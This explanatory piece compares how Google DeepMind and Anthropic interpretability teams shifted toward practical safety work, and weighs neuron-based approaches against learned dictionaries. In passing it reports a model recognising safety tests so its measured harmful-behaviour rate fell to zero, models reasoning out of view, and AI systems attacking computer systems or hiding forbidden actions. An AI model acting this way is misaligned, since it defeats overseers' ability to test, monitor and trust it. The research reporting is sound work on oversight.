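Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. The first announced its decision in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now chooses problems that could help make future AI systems safe, and measures progress by how well a method performs on a related task with a clear result. It had several reasons to doubt that near-complete reverse-engineering was close:

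- Superposition, especially across layers, remained a major obstacle.
- Learned dictionaries had large errors that showed no sign of disappearing.
- Self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret.
- Current models use tools and work through long exchanges, which makes their algorithms much more complex.
- Models designed to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for leading systems.

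The team also argued that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour, the measured rate unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal values, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without tracing a circuit. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this direction.

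Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research. Recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may no longer reveal a problem. Some AI systems have also attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

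Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the long-term goal. If a network's neurons are already interpretable, researchers can skip the slow step of training a dictionary and have AI agents run huge numbers of experiments on the network itself. Tigges and colleagues likewise argue for studying a model directly instead of through a learned substitute.

The neuron studies weaken some of Google DeepMind's reasons more than others. Neurons have no reconstruction error, so that objection to dictionaries doesn't apply to them, but the objection about self-repair still does. None of the studies explains a long sequence of actions with tools. Anthropic's reasons are mainly about urgency, so they would still matter even if full reverse-engineering were possible in ten years. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out full reverse-engineering either, and describes it as one bet among several.

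The team also wants ambitious research to be shown useful on practical tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a first test of this kind for neurons. Neurons from open models were generally better at detecting harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.
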